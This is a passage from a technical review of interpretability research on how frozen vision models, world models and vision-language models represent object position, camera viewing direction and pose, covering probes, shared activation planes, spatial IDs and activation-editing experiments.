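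Dividing by the ceiling doesn't solve this. The variance in this layer is spread evenly over 99 directions, so the ceiling is 1/99, the same as the fraction the code explains. The layer seems almost to ignore position when judged by the raw fraction, but to have an ideal linear code when judged by its share of the ceiling, which is 100 percent. The problem is less extreme when units overlap. If they have the 20-degree tuning that fits InceptionV1's curve detectors, the sine and cosine of the angle explain 43 percent of the variance, and the rest is in higher harmonics.

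This limits what we can conclude from the SVG-World result. A fixed program draws the images, and they vary only in the 12 positions, the four facing directions and the four skin colours, which cover a narrow range. The 82 percent of DINOv3's variance that position doesn't linearly explain must come from facing direction, skin colour and *nonlinear* effects of position, including overlap between objects. A flexible regression from the positions to the activation would measure how much comes from position. If it explained most of the variance, DINOv3's activations would vary mainly with position, along a curved surface.

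### When a small share matters

A later layer can use a factor that accounts for little of the variance by giving it large weights, as a probe does, but a method that compares whole activations by distance can't weight factors this way. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that relies on such distances. The planner uses a world model, a network that predicts how an activation will change after an action, to search for actions whose predicted activation is close to the activation for a picture of the goal.

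On average, a principal component with variance $\lambda$ adds $2\lambda$ to the squared distance between two activations. A coordinate that accounts for 1 percent of the variance therefore contributes only 1 percent of the average squared distance, even if a probe reads it perfectly. Similarly, Mohan and colleagues found that the orientation of gratings could still be read from layers where it had little effect on similarity.

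In one of the planning tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. Hu and colleagues compared distances between activations with distances between the true states. The rank correlation was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for a model that uses DINOv2's activations, although probes recovered most of the state accurately from both. They then trained LeWorldModel with an extra term that rewards agreement between the two kinds of distance. Average planning success rose in all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one search method. Training the model to make the state easier to decode gave less consistent gains, so the improvement seems to come from the closer agreement between distances.

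Earlier results suggested that probe scores are a poor guide to planning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model matched or beat a rival on position probes in a two-room maze but planned less well. When Singh reproduced the work, a mistake in the test setup produced images that looked right but differed from the training images. The planner did worse than choosing random actions, while a position probe still had an R² of 0.99.

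### Codes for new combinations

Linear codes may also matter when factors appear in new combinations. A network might see cups on the left, cups on the right and vases on the right, and later have to recognise a vase on the left. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what activations must look like if linear readouts are to handle every such combination. For factors with two values each, they proved that the activation must be a sum with one part per factor,

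$$a(c_1,\dots,c_k)=u_{1,c_1}+u_{2,c_2}+\dots+u_{k,c_k},$$

and that changes in different factors must be perpendicular. In the example, the four activations form a rectangle. Moving an object from left to right adds the same step for a cup as for a vase, and this step is perpendicular to the one from cup to vase.

The proof assumes that gradient descent fits the readouts with a standard classification loss. It also requires each readout to classify every combination correctly and give the same probabilities, whichever permitted set of combinations it was fitted on. Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the two values of a factor. If that boundary is the same for every training set, all activations with the same value of that factor must lie equally far from it. Changing any other factor then moves the activation parallel to the boundary, which produces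 the rectangle.

Uselis and colleagues dropped the strict requirement of identical probabilities and constructed activations that linear readouts classify perfectly, although sums of separate parts explain as little as 32 percent of the variance. The word "requires" in their title therefore applies to an ideal form of generalisation, and a network can handle new combinations even if its activations are not exactly a perpendicular sum. In the same setting, a perpendicular sum is also sufficient for generalisation, but only with linear readouts, so this result doesn't conflict with the experiment by Liang and colleagues in which a convolutional network received separate codes for two coordinates and still failed on new pairs.

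To test real networks, Uselis and colleagues estimated each part by averaging all activations that share a factor value. They kept only the directions that the probes use and rescaled these to equal variance. Sums of the parts explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, compared with 12 to 42 percent in an untrained network. The average cosine similarity between directions for different factors (0 means perpendicular) was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 without training. Probes trained on only a tenth of all combinations classified unseen combinations more accurately in networks where the sums explained more of the variance. The same probes determine both the directions kept and the accuracy, so part of this correlation may come from the method.

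Uselis and colleagues call a representation linear if the factors' contributions add up, whereas Kutluozen and colleagues mean that the activation changes in proportion to each factor. Under the first definition, the contributions for successive positions can lie on any curve, so a layer with a separate place code for each coordinate would count as fully linear but have a very low reverse score. In one CLIP-type model, the contributions for vertical position in dSprites formed a nearly straight line, while those for orientation, which covered only a quarter turn, formed a smooth curve in two dimensions.

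Probes can also work on new combinations of factors when those factors don't dominate the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues held out half of the combinations of two factors in 3D Shapes. DINOv3's probes had an R² of 0.95 on the held-out combinations, compared with the usual 0.96, although the factors explained only 11 percent of the variance. The untrained network's probes did no worse on the held-out combinations either, so success on this easy test is weak evidence of learning.

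Training the probes on only a tenth of the position combinations tells us more about place codes than the additive score does. Suppose a layer has 100 units, one for each cell of a 10-by-10 grid of positions. The best sum of a horizontal part and a vertical part explains only 18 percent of the layer's variance. But probes trained on every cell give equal weight to all units in a column or row. Keeping only the directions they use leaves the column and row totals, which are exactly additive, so the code would get an additive score of 100 percent. If the probes are trained on only ten cells, the data contain no information about the weights for the other 90 units, and the readouts at those positions would be arbitrary. Accurate readouts of unseen positions therefore rule out a joint place code whose units don't overlap, which the additive score alone might not.

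## A shared plane for viewing direction

Moving an object across a picture changes which pixels it covers, so a probe on raw pixels can often decode its position. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) removed this cue from the related task of decoding the direction from which the camera views a scene.

Each of Ding's rendered scenes contains a red sphere and a blue sphere of equal size on a chequered floor, with a lamp that casts shadows. As the camera moves around them, the renderer adjusts its aim and zoom to keep the centres of the spheres on the same two pixels. Their positions in the picture therefore give no information about the viewing direction. The remaining cues are the apparent size of each sphere, the shading, the shadows and the perspective of the floor. The viewing direction $\alpha$ is the horizontal angle between the camera's axis and the perpendicular to the line joining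 the spheres.

Ding showed these images to eight frozen networks, which are pretrained and receive no further training. At each layer, Ding averaged the activations over a small square at the centre of each sphere to get one activation per sphere. The square lies inside the sphere's outline in every view.

### One matrix for every scene

For each scene and camera path, Ding subtracted the average activation over the path, which removes anything that stays constant, such as the size of the spheres. The remaining change $\tilde h$ in the difference between the two spheres' activations should then follow

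$$\tilde h(\alpha)\approx W\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha\\ \sin\alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two columns of the matrix $W$ span a plane in the space of activations, and $W$ has to be the same for every scene. Ding fitted $W$ on 33 scenes, used 7 others to choose the layer, and tested it on the remaining 8.

This is a stricter test than decoding. Suppose that each scene traces a circle in one of ten perpendicular planes, depending on its floor colour. A decoder can add up the ten cosine coordinates and the ten sine coordinates to recover $\alpha$ exactly. But a single matrix must predict the same movement for every scene, so its best prediction is a circle one tenth the size in all ten planes at once, which explains only 10 percent of the variance.

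The test predicts the activation from the factor, like the reverse score that Kutluozen and colleagues used. The two scores aren't comparable, though, because Ding first removed the differences between scenes. When those differences were left in, $\alpha$ explained only 14 percent of the variance in one layer of the image generator PixArt-α.

One plane fits scenes with different sphere sizes, spacings and lighting directions relative to the pair. This is more informative than finding a plane within a single scene, which would be weak evidence because any code that varies smoothly with an angle has a first harmonic.

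### Cameras outside the training range

Ding also fitted linear probes that predict $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$ from a single image, without subtracting any averages. A good score is weak evidence by itself, because a few visible measurements may be enough to determine the direction. Ding therefore trained a small neural network on those measurements alone: the position and area of each sphere's outline, and the area, offset and shape of each shadow.

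The training cameras moved along six circles that pass through both spheres, and the test cameras moved along four ellipses around the pair. Ding counted a test view as within coverage if its camera was less than 0.25 sphere separations from the nearest training camera, and as outside coverage if it was at least 0.5 separations away. This gave 200 views within coverage and 203 outside. Random guesses would be wrong by 90 degrees on average.

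| | Variance explained by the shared plane | Probe error within coverage | Probe error outside coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 71% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 87% | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 | 68% | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52% | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| DINOv2 | 69% | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | 53% | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | 54% | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | 41% | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Measured shapes and shadows | – | 2.4° | 63.4° |

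The first four networks are diffusion models, and SigLIP, like CLIP, matches images with captions. Within coverage, the decoder of measured shapes and shadows did as well as the best network. Outside coverage, its error rose to 63 degrees, while the error for seven of the eight networks stayed between 6 and 8 degrees. Linear probes on the networks' inputs, before the first layer, had errors of 73 to 98 degrees outside coverage. The networks' layers therefore put direction into a form that a linear map can extend to new camera positions, which neither the inputs nor the measurements allowed.

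These results don't show that the networks represent an abstract angle. The measurements leave out shading and the floor pattern, so the probes may rely on unmeasured visual cues that happen to extend well. Ding points out that cues which vary with $\alpha$ in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane. Every view outside coverage also had a camera elevation not found in any training view with a similar $\alpha$, so the test can't separate the effect of a new position from that of a new elevation. Only the probe was extrapolating, since the networks may well have seen such viewpoints in their original training. Untrained copies of the eight networks would be a useful further control, as they were for object position.

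Stable Diffusion 3 had the strongest plane but the least accurate probe, while MAE and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the most accurate probes within coverage and middling planes. Part of this mismatch may come from the method, because Ding chose the best layer separately for each test (blocks 1 and 12 for Stable Diffusion 3). But the ten-plane example shows that a mismatch is possible even within one layer.

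### Where the plane forms in PixArt-α

PixArt-α is a diffusion transformer that generates pictures from text. It has 28 blocks, numbered from 0. To probe it, Ding added the same noise to every rendered view of a scene. At the noise level used for most of the analysis, the shared plane explained 30 percent of the variance at the input, 42 percent at block 5, 71 percent at block 6 and 52 percent at block 7. The jump at block 6 appeared with three different prompts, and also in DiT-XL/2, which receives no text. When each view had its own noise, the plane still explained 34 percent.

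About 76 percent of the variance lay in the plane, so most of the movement within it followed the predicted curve. The remaining variance could include higher harmonics. A layer of broadly tuned units with the same preferred directions in every scene would also produce a strong shared plane, because most of the layer's variance would be in the first harmonic.

Ding calls the plane relational because it explains 71 percent of the variance in the difference between the two spheres' activations but only 5 percent for either sphere alone. The 5 percent figure seems inconsistent with another result, in which a plane explained 47 percent of the variance when Ding joined the two activations into one long list. The fit treats each number in the list separately, so the 47 percent should be a weighted average of what separate fits to the two spheres would explain. If each explained 5 percent, the average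 would also be 5 percent.

The figures are compatible if the 5 percent comes from a single matrix used for both spheres. If the two activations move in opposite directions as the camera turns, one matrix for both would predict almost nothing. Subtracting one activation from the other, however, would double the movement and cancel whatever the spheres have in common. On this reading, both activations encode the viewing direction, but with opposite signs.

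Attention between the two spheres' tokens was close to uniform at block 6 and peaked in blocks 9 to 21, so the plane seems to form before these tokens exchange much information.

### Editing the plane

To test whether later blocks depend on the plane, Ding edited the activations at block 6, inside the two squares at the spheres' centres. One edit set each sphere's coordinates in the plane to their average, which removed about 31 percent of the variance in its activations. Another moved the coordinates to those of the opposite viewing direction. Ding then used probes fitted on unedited activations to read $\alpha$ from later blocks.

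| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at the last block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7° | 7° |
| Set the plane's coordinates to their average | 37° | 13° |
| Do the same to six other directions with slightly more variance | 9° | 8° |
| Move the plane's coordinates to the opposite direction | 95° | 29° |
| Make an equally large shift in a random plane | 27° | 11° |

The first edit damaged the direction information far more than removing a similar amount of other variance did, so later blocks get much of that information through the plane. But the edit that should have reversed the direction did not do so. At block 7 the decoded directions lay about 90 degrees from both the original direction and the reversed one, and by the last block they had mostly returned to the original. Attention could have restored the original direction from the tokens for the floor and the shadows, which were not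 edited.

Ding then tried to rotate the view in a generated picture. Ding first ran the generator backwards from a rendered image to a noisy version of it, then forwards again, which reproduced 8 of 16 test images faithfully. For those 8, Ding repeated the forward run while holding the plane's coordinates at the target direction in blocks 2 to 12, at every step. The edits changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the floor. When Ding matched each result to the most similar true rendering of the scene, the view had moved by at most 7 degrees, although the target was 90 or 180 degrees away.

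A second method adjusted the noisy image at each step, instead of the activations, to shift the output of a probe at block 6 to a direction 90 degrees away. This could bring the probe's output within 10 degrees of the target, but the spheres only changed colour and the perspective of the floor hardly changed. Stronger adjustments degraded the scene. The spheres fill 5 percent of the picture but received 42 percent of the adjustment. Changing their colour was the easiest way to change the probe's output.

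These results show that the plane at the spheres does not control the viewpoint of the whole picture. PixArt-α may have some other code that does, perhaps spread over the floor and background. The results come from eight images and one network, and edits to position and direction do change behaviour in some other networks.

### Other shapes and scanned objects

Ding rendered the same camera views again with different contents. The table gives each probe's error within coverage, then outside coverage. The noise level here is lower, so the plane for spheres explains 63 percent instead of 71.

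| Scenes | Variance explained by PixArt-α's plane | PixArt-α probe | DINOv2 probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue spheres | 63% | 5° / 7° | 3° / 7° |
| Varied lighting | 62% | 6° / 8° | 2° / 7° |
| Varied colours | 52% | 10° / 12° | 3° / 6° |
| Varied floors | 61% | 10° / 40° | 6° / 17° |
| Cylinders | 35% | 3° / 68° | 1° / 55° |
| Cubes lined up with the pair | 34% | 4° / 34° | 2° / 70° |
| Cubes lined up with the room | 32% | 4° / 10° | 3° / 32° |
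| Shapes, colours, floors and lighting all varied | 31% | 17° / 59° | 7° / 34° |
| Scanned household objects | 0% | 23° / 94° | 10° / 48° |

Both probes failed outside coverage for cylinders and for cubes lined up with the pair. The visible top of a cylinder and the visible faces of such a cube are good cues to direction among the training cameras, but they also change with the camera's elevation, so a probe that relies on them makes errors at new elevations. PixArt-α's probe extrapolated well for cubes lined up with the room. These cubes have a different orientation relative to the pair in each scene, so their faces are not a consistent cue for a probe to rely on.

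The plane changed less than the probes' errors suggest. A plane fitted only on red and blue spheres explained 51 percent of the variance in scenes with other colours, compared with 52 percent for a plane fitted on those scenes. For cylinders, it explained 22 percent, compared with 35 percent for a plane fitted on cylinders. A probe can therefore fail to extrapolate even when the network has a partly shared plane.

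The shared plane disappeared with scanned household objects under realistic lighting. Each pair of objects still had its own plane, which explained about a quarter of the variance on a camera path left out of the fitting. Probes fitted within one scene were accurate to about 3 degrees within the range of views used for fitting, but outside that range their errors were 84 degrees for PixArt-α and 70 degrees for DINOv2.

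Stable Diffusion 1.5 was an exception among the probes fitted across scenes. Its error on scanned objects was about 7 degrees within coverage and 14 outside, although its best shared plane explained only 14 percent of the variance. MAE's errors were 12 and 22 degrees, and its plane explained 6 percent. So a probe can work on new objects and new cameras without a strong shared plane. PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 had errors above 90 degrees outside coverage, no matter how large an area Ding averaged around each object.

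### Pose in other frozen networks

Other recent experiments also find that orientation is easy to decode for familiar content and harder for new solid objects. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated photographs, or single objects within them, in the picture plane in one-degree steps. Linear probes for the sine and cosine recovered the angle from the image encoders of four vision-language models with an average error below 3 degrees. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each set of images and tested it on angles between those used in training. The result therefore resembles Ding's accurate probes within a single scene and doesn't show that different photographs share a code.

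Gopinath and colleagues also copied numbers from one image's activation into another's until the probe's output matched the first image's angle. This took at least 540,000 numbers in one model and 128,000 in another, and they concluded that orientation is spread diffusely. A diffuse spread is compatible with a simple code, because a circle in a single plane can involve every unit, as it does with cosine tuning.

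A shared code does seem to exist for rotation in the picture plane. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) describes a linear probe that classified the rotation between a handwritten character and its rotated copy as one of nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees. On alphabets not used to fit the probe, its accuracy was 93 percent with DINOv2, 83 percent with CLIP and 78 percent with SigLIP, compared with 11 percent by chance.

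Probes transfer less well to new objects when the objects turn in depth. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used turntable pictures of 73 products and tested each probe on products left out of its training. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes on the image encoders of three vision-language models scored 98 or more at detecting whether an object had turned. They scored 28 to 30 at judging whether the turn was small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 at picking the exact angle from nine. The low scores for angle make sense because a turn in depth reveals surfaces that differ from object to object. They also fit Ding's finding that each pair of scanned objects has its own plane.

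*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) measured pose without fitting a probe. For each picture of one of 125 objects, it used the similarity of patch tokens to find the closest matches among 162 renderings of the same object, and it repeated this for 31 versions of pretrained networks. When the picture was a rendering, 8 percent of the five best matches were more than 90 degrees from the correct rotation, compared with 44 percent when it was a real photograph. This agrees with the loss Ding saw on realistic scenes, although here the photographs also had to match renderings, which look different for reasons other than pose. On photographs, DINOv2 did best, MAE was close behind, and networks trained only to name objects did worst.

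The evidence on MAE is mixed. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on pairs of activations to tell whether two views showed the same object or its mirror image. The classifier failed at every layer of MAE. This task is harder than reading an angle because it requires comparing shapes across two poses, so MAE may still contain information about pose. They also plotted DINOv2 and DINOv3 activations for one block figure as it turned through 360 degrees. In the first two principal components, the points formed a smooth loop in order of angle at layer 16, but not at layer 3.

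Networks can also reach the same accuracy with quite different activations. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, fitted linear probes to 14 frozen models. On household objects, the probes for all 14 predicted rotation with an R² of about 0.70. For the joint angles of hands, probes on five image encoders were equally accurate, with an R² near 0.55. Yet a standard measure of similarity between the encoders' activations was as low as 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. As in Ding's results, the accuracy of a probe did not determine the form of the code. However, the similarity measure covers the whole activation, so the five encoders could still represent joint angles in the same way and differ in everything else.

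## Editing position and direction in world models and vision-language models

A linear probe can read information that the network doesn't use, because the probe's weights are fitted separately from the network's. For example, if a layer stores an object's horizontal position in one unit and the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero, a probe can read the position with an R² of 1 even though nothing later in the network depends on it. An intervention reveals this, because changing the unit doesn't change the output. Similarly, in Ding's edits to PixArt-α, a probe could read the viewing direction, but editing its plane hardly changed the direction in the generated picture.

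Interventions can also mislead. A large edit may change the output simply because it pushes an activation to a value that never occurs in normal use. Random edits of the same size can check for this. If a second probe reads a new position from the edited layer, the edit has changed the representation, but only a change in the network's own image, answer or movement shows that the network uses that representation.

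### Following the curve in a world model

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two ways of moving an activation from $h_0$ to $h_1$. Linear steering follows the straight line

$$h(t)=(1-t)\,h_0+t\,h_1 .$$

Manifold steering first fits a smooth curve $s(u)$ through the average activations for successive values of a factor. It then changes the value $u$ step by step and stays on the curve:

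$$h(t)=s\big((1-t)\,u_0+t\,u_1\big).$$

Their video test used Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth to leave a valley. The team trained a small world model to predict the next frame from the current frame and an action. Its encoder compresses each 128-by-128-pixel frame into 64 numbers. They recorded these numbers over 100 episodes, sorted them by the car's position, and fitted the curve through the averages.

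They then moved the activation from position −0.4 to 0.4, on a track that runs from −1.2 to 0.6, and decoded the intermediate activations into frames. In the frames along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. In those along the straight line, the car was blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to its destination.

A place code would produce this contrast. If two positions activate different units, the point halfway between their activations has both sets of units at half strength, which is evidence for a car in two places. On a flat circle, by contrast, the straight line between the activations for 0 and 90 degrees passes through every angle in between, in order, and the activation only shortens, reaching 71 percent of its original length at the midpoint.

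The statistics for this task are weaker evidence than the frames. Wurgaft and colleagues compare the activation curve with a "behaviour" curve, but for the car they calculated behaviour from the encoder's activation, by converting its distances from the average activations into a probability for each position. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99. But both curves pass through the positions in the same order, which alone makes a high correlation likely, as it did for Isomap's axes on the rendered faces.

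The team also ran the test in reverse, adjusting the straight path until its calculated behaviour followed the behaviour curve. The adjusted path's average distance from the activation curve was 0.29, compared with 2.22 for the straight path and 0.20 for manifold steering. But the team calculated behaviour from distances to 128 known points in a 64-dimensional space, and those distances determine an activation's location. The path therefore had to return close to the activation curve, regardless of what the rest of the network does with position.

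Straight-line distances between activations correlated at only 0.06 with distances along the behaviour curve, and this correlation does give evidence about the encoder. The activations for the wall on the far left and the goal on the right lie close together, so the encoder's curve nearly closes into a loop. An evenly traced circle would still give a correlation of about 0.63, so the curve probably folds elsewhere too. A linear probe nevertheless recovered the car's position with an R² of about 0.95.

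The decoded frames are therefore the only test of the model's own output, and they cover one pair of positions. It is unsurprising that the edit had some effect, because the model predicts the next frame by adding a correction to the current one, and the decoder that produces this correction receives the current frame only through the encoder's 64 numbers. The comparison between the two paths is more informative because it shows that the decoder handles points on the curve properly and points off it badly.

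In its language model experiments, the team measured real outputs while steering Llama 3.1 8B from one answer to another on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Manifold steering moved the probability through the days in order, while linear steering skipped some. The team also summed the distances between the steered outputs and those the model gives without edits. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 with manifold steering and 0.93 with linear steering. Across four tasks, the total for linear steering was on average 2.8 times as large.

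Another test is closer to position in an image. The prompt was a long random walk over 25 words that the researchers had arranged in a 5-by-5 grid, and the fitted surface had two coordinates. Moving along one coordinate changed the row of the predicted words but not their column. In these experiments, manifold steering replaced only the 64 leading components of the activation, while linear steering replaced all of it, so the larger edit may account for part of the damage from linear steering.

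### A ring for motion direction

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of motion in V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained to predict the activations of masked parts of a video. Their 392 test videos show, from above, a ball rolling across a floor in 8 directions, at 7 speeds and from 7 starting positions. Linear probes could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network.

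At that depth, most units in the fully connected part of the layers respond to direction. Joseph and colleagues fitted each unit's response with a constant, a cosine and a sine of the direction. The units' preferred directions covered all 360 degrees and together formed a ring. The first layer had no such order. Speed produced no ring at any point, as we would expect from topology, because the slowest and fastest speeds don't meet. The fit doesn't show how narrowly the units are tuned, because it models each unit's response as a single cosine-shaped curve.

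Editing the activations only within the ring had little effect on the direction that a probe read from them. The team therefore built a larger edit at layer 8 of the 24-layer model:

1. They fitted a linear probe for the sine and cosine of the direction.
2. They removed the two dimensions that the probe uses from every activation, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. This took 25 probes, which together span 50 dimensions.
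3. They changed an activation's coordinates in these dimensions until all the chosen probes read the target direction.

They built the edit from 240 videos, applied it to 103 others, and measured the result with a new probe fitted only on those 103. The target was always 90 degrees. Without an edit, the new probe's readings were off by 82.9 degrees on average. Edits based on one to five probes left an error above 50 degrees, and an edit based on 20 probes reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

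Joseph and colleagues conclude that the code for direction is high-dimensional, but the number of probes can overstate its dimension. A least-squares probe can fit $\cos\theta$ only if some units covary with it. The units' covariances with $\cos\theta$ form one direction in activation space, and their covariances with $\sin\theta$ form another. Removing these two directions would leave a linear probe nothing to fit on the same videos. The repeated procedure instead removes the direction of each probe's weights. This direction can differ from the covariance direction because a probe gives little weight to noisy units, even when they carry part of the signal. Some of the signal can therefore remain for the next probe to fit.

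A much simpler edit might therefore work, namely adding the average activation for 90 degrees and subtracting the average for the ball's actual direction. On average, this changes every linear readout of the layer by exactly as much as a real change of direction does. The failure of the ring edit is harder to explain this way. The fully connected units may only add to an activation that already contains information about direction from elsewhere, so that editing them leaves that information in place.

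Even the successful edit does not show that V-JEPA 2 uses the representation that was edited, because a probe measured the edit's success. A stronger test would pass the edited activations to the part of V-JEPA 2 that predicts hidden patches and check whether the ball's predicted position changes. Such a test is easier with robot policies, because a researcher can edit the representation of a wrist's angle and see whether the wrist turns as expected.

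The team did intervene in how the network computes direction, by blocking attention between patches up to three places and one time step apart in the layers where direction becomes readable. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still photographs fell only from 33.7 to 33.1 percent. So the network computes direction by comparing neighbouring patches over short times. The team found no sign that it reuses the result to recognise physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing. The probe directions for that task overlapped with those for motion direction no more than random ones would.

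### Spatial IDs

Vision-language models answer questions about a picture, so a researcher can measure an edit's effect on the answer. An image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens. A language model then processes these tokens, followed by those of the question. Each token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so information can pass from the visual tokens to the word "mug" in the question, but not from the word to the visual tokens.

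Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, first looked for where these models represent an object's location. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, with the same question. They then copied the activations of some tokens from the mirrored run into the original run, one layer at a time. Copying the visual tokens reversed the model's preference between "left" and "right" in early layers but lost its effect in later layers, where copying all the text tokens worked instead. Copying only the words that name the objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers.

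This suggested that the model attaches a location to the object's name. To isolate it, Kang and colleagues placed rendered objects in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid, on top of random natural backgrounds, and asked questions such as "Is there a mug?" Let $\phi(o;i,j)$ be the activation at the name of object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, and let $\bar\phi(o)$ be its average over the 16 cells. The spatial ID of a cell is

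$$\Delta(i,j)=\frac1N\sum_{o}\big[\phi(o;i,j)-\bar\phi(o)\big].$$

Subtracting $\bar\phi(o)$ removes whatever stays the same as the object moves, such as the meaning of the word, and averaging over $N$ objects removes what is specific to each one. The 16 IDs formed an approximate grid when plotted along the model's horizontal and vertical directions.

Kang and colleagues propose that the spatial IDs arise when attention at the word "mug" selects the visual token that shows the mug and copies its content, which includes a code for the token's position in the picture. In support, a rank-3 linear map from the position code to the spatial IDs explained at least about 85 percent of the IDs' variance.

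The team tested whether the IDs affect answers by adding the ID of one cell to the activation for an object's name and subtracting the ID of the cell on the opposite side. This edit reversed the preferred answer in a median of about 64 percent of cases across 11 models and a set of everyday photographs. Noise of the same length reversed it in 29.5 percent, a high rate for an edit that carries no information about position. The edits were probably very large, since the stated scaling makes each ID five times as long as the activation it changes.

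The pattern of the answers is better evidence than the number of reversals, because noise would not produce that pattern. Moving an object's ID away from another object made the model more likely to answer "far", and moving it between two others made the model more likely to agree that the object was between them. In LLaVA-1.5, changing the vertical ID also shifted answers about which object was in front, so the model seems to infer depth from height in the picture.

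Some evidence suggests that the IDs matter even when they are not edited. When LLaVA-1.5 and a Llama model answered a left-right question incorrectly, the locations stored at the two names tended to be wrong too.

### Objects and their backgrounds

If the name gets the location from the object's own visual tokens, editing those tokens should change the answer. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested this in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (March 2026), using pictures of three objects in a row. A typical picture shows a red, a green and a blue square, and the question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

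Their edit changes where a token seems to come from without changing its colour. The original picture has a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, and the team made a second picture with the squares swapped. They then replaced the tokens of each square in the original with those of the same-coloured square in the second picture. Every slot still holds the same colour, but the red tokens now come from the right of a picture and the blue tokens from the left. If the model relies on positions stored in the tokens, it should answer "blue".

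Copying the squares' tokens reliably changed the answer only when the strips of background above and below the squares were copied too. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying both worked at every point from the encoder's output up to layer 24 of the language model's 28. Linear probes fitted on the squares' tokens also classified the background tokens as left, middle or right, in strips lined up with the squares. The background tokens therefore carry the order of nearby objects, and that information can override an edit to the objects alone. Ding's edits to PixArt-α left the floor and the shadows untouched, which may also be why they faded in later blocks.

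The language model can also work out the order without position information from the image encoder. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the centre of a picture, and replaced the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the 33 percent expected from guessing. In this setting, copying the squares' tokens alone did change the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. They conclude that the image encoder is the main source of position information and the language model is a backup.

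Cui and colleagues then tried to strengthen the encoder's signal on everyday photographs by adding the probes' directions to all the visual tokens. This corrected 40 percent of Gemma-3-4b's mistakes about spatial relations and 54 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10 and 13 percent for random directions. It is less clear what the edit strengthened, because directions from a horizontal probe corrected 33 percent of mistakes about above and below, almost as many as the 35 percent from a vertical probe. They take this as a sign that both axes share one code for order, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit works by making horizontal position clearer.

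### Editing at different stages

Kang and colleagues changed answers by editing single words, while Cui and colleagues had to change whole strips of the picture. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, edited both the words and the picture in the same models. They showed each model pairs of pictures in which two objects swap positions, and copied activations between the two runs. The answer changed to match the copied activations when these came from the visual tokens in early and middle layers, from the objects' names in the question in middle layers, or from the final token before the answer in late layers. So the two earlier studies appear to have edited the same information at different stages.

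The table shows how often three kinds of edit reversed the answer. The first two rows are averages over all layers, and the third is the rate at the most effective layer.

| Edit | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all visual tokens | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| Copy the objects' tokens and strips | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| Exchange the locations stored at the two names | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |

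Copying visual tokens also moved the location stored at the names towards its value in the other picture, which links the first two stages. For the last row, Song and colleagues extracted location IDs from the names, much as Kang's team did, and added the difference between the IDs of the two locations. Adding random directions or shuffled IDs of the same size had much weaker effects. But exchanging two locations does not test the shape of the code, because any two points lie on a straight line.

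The same edit worked when the model read a description of the scene instead of seeing a picture, with peaks of 54 to 87 percent. The location stored at a name is therefore not specifically visual. The model also needs more than the objects' locations to answer a question, because "Is the mug left of the vase?" and "Is the vase left of the mug?" involve the same two locations. Song and colleagues found a separate direction that marks which object the question is about. Strengthening it made the models more consistent when the two objects swapped roles in the question.

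The results for strips still conflict. Strips had a strong effect in Cui's experiments but a weak one in Song's, even in Pixtral, which both teams tested. Averaging over layers can't explain this, because under the same averaging, copying all the visual tokens reversed ten times as many of Pixtral's answers as copying strips did. In Song's scenes, the rest of the picture seems to preserve much of the original layout.

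Kang's and Cui's results also seem to conflict over depth. In Kang's experiments the visual tokens stopped mattering after the middle layers, but in Cui's they still mattered at layer 24. The difference probably comes from the questions they asked. Kang asked whether an object was on the left or right, which the model can answer from locations stored at the names. Cui asked for the colour of an object in a given place, so the model has to use the visual tokens again after identifying the place. Cui's edits to the final token fit this explanation, since edits in layers 20 to 22 transferred the position of the chosen square, and only edits in later layers transferred its colour.

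### Drawing a box around an object

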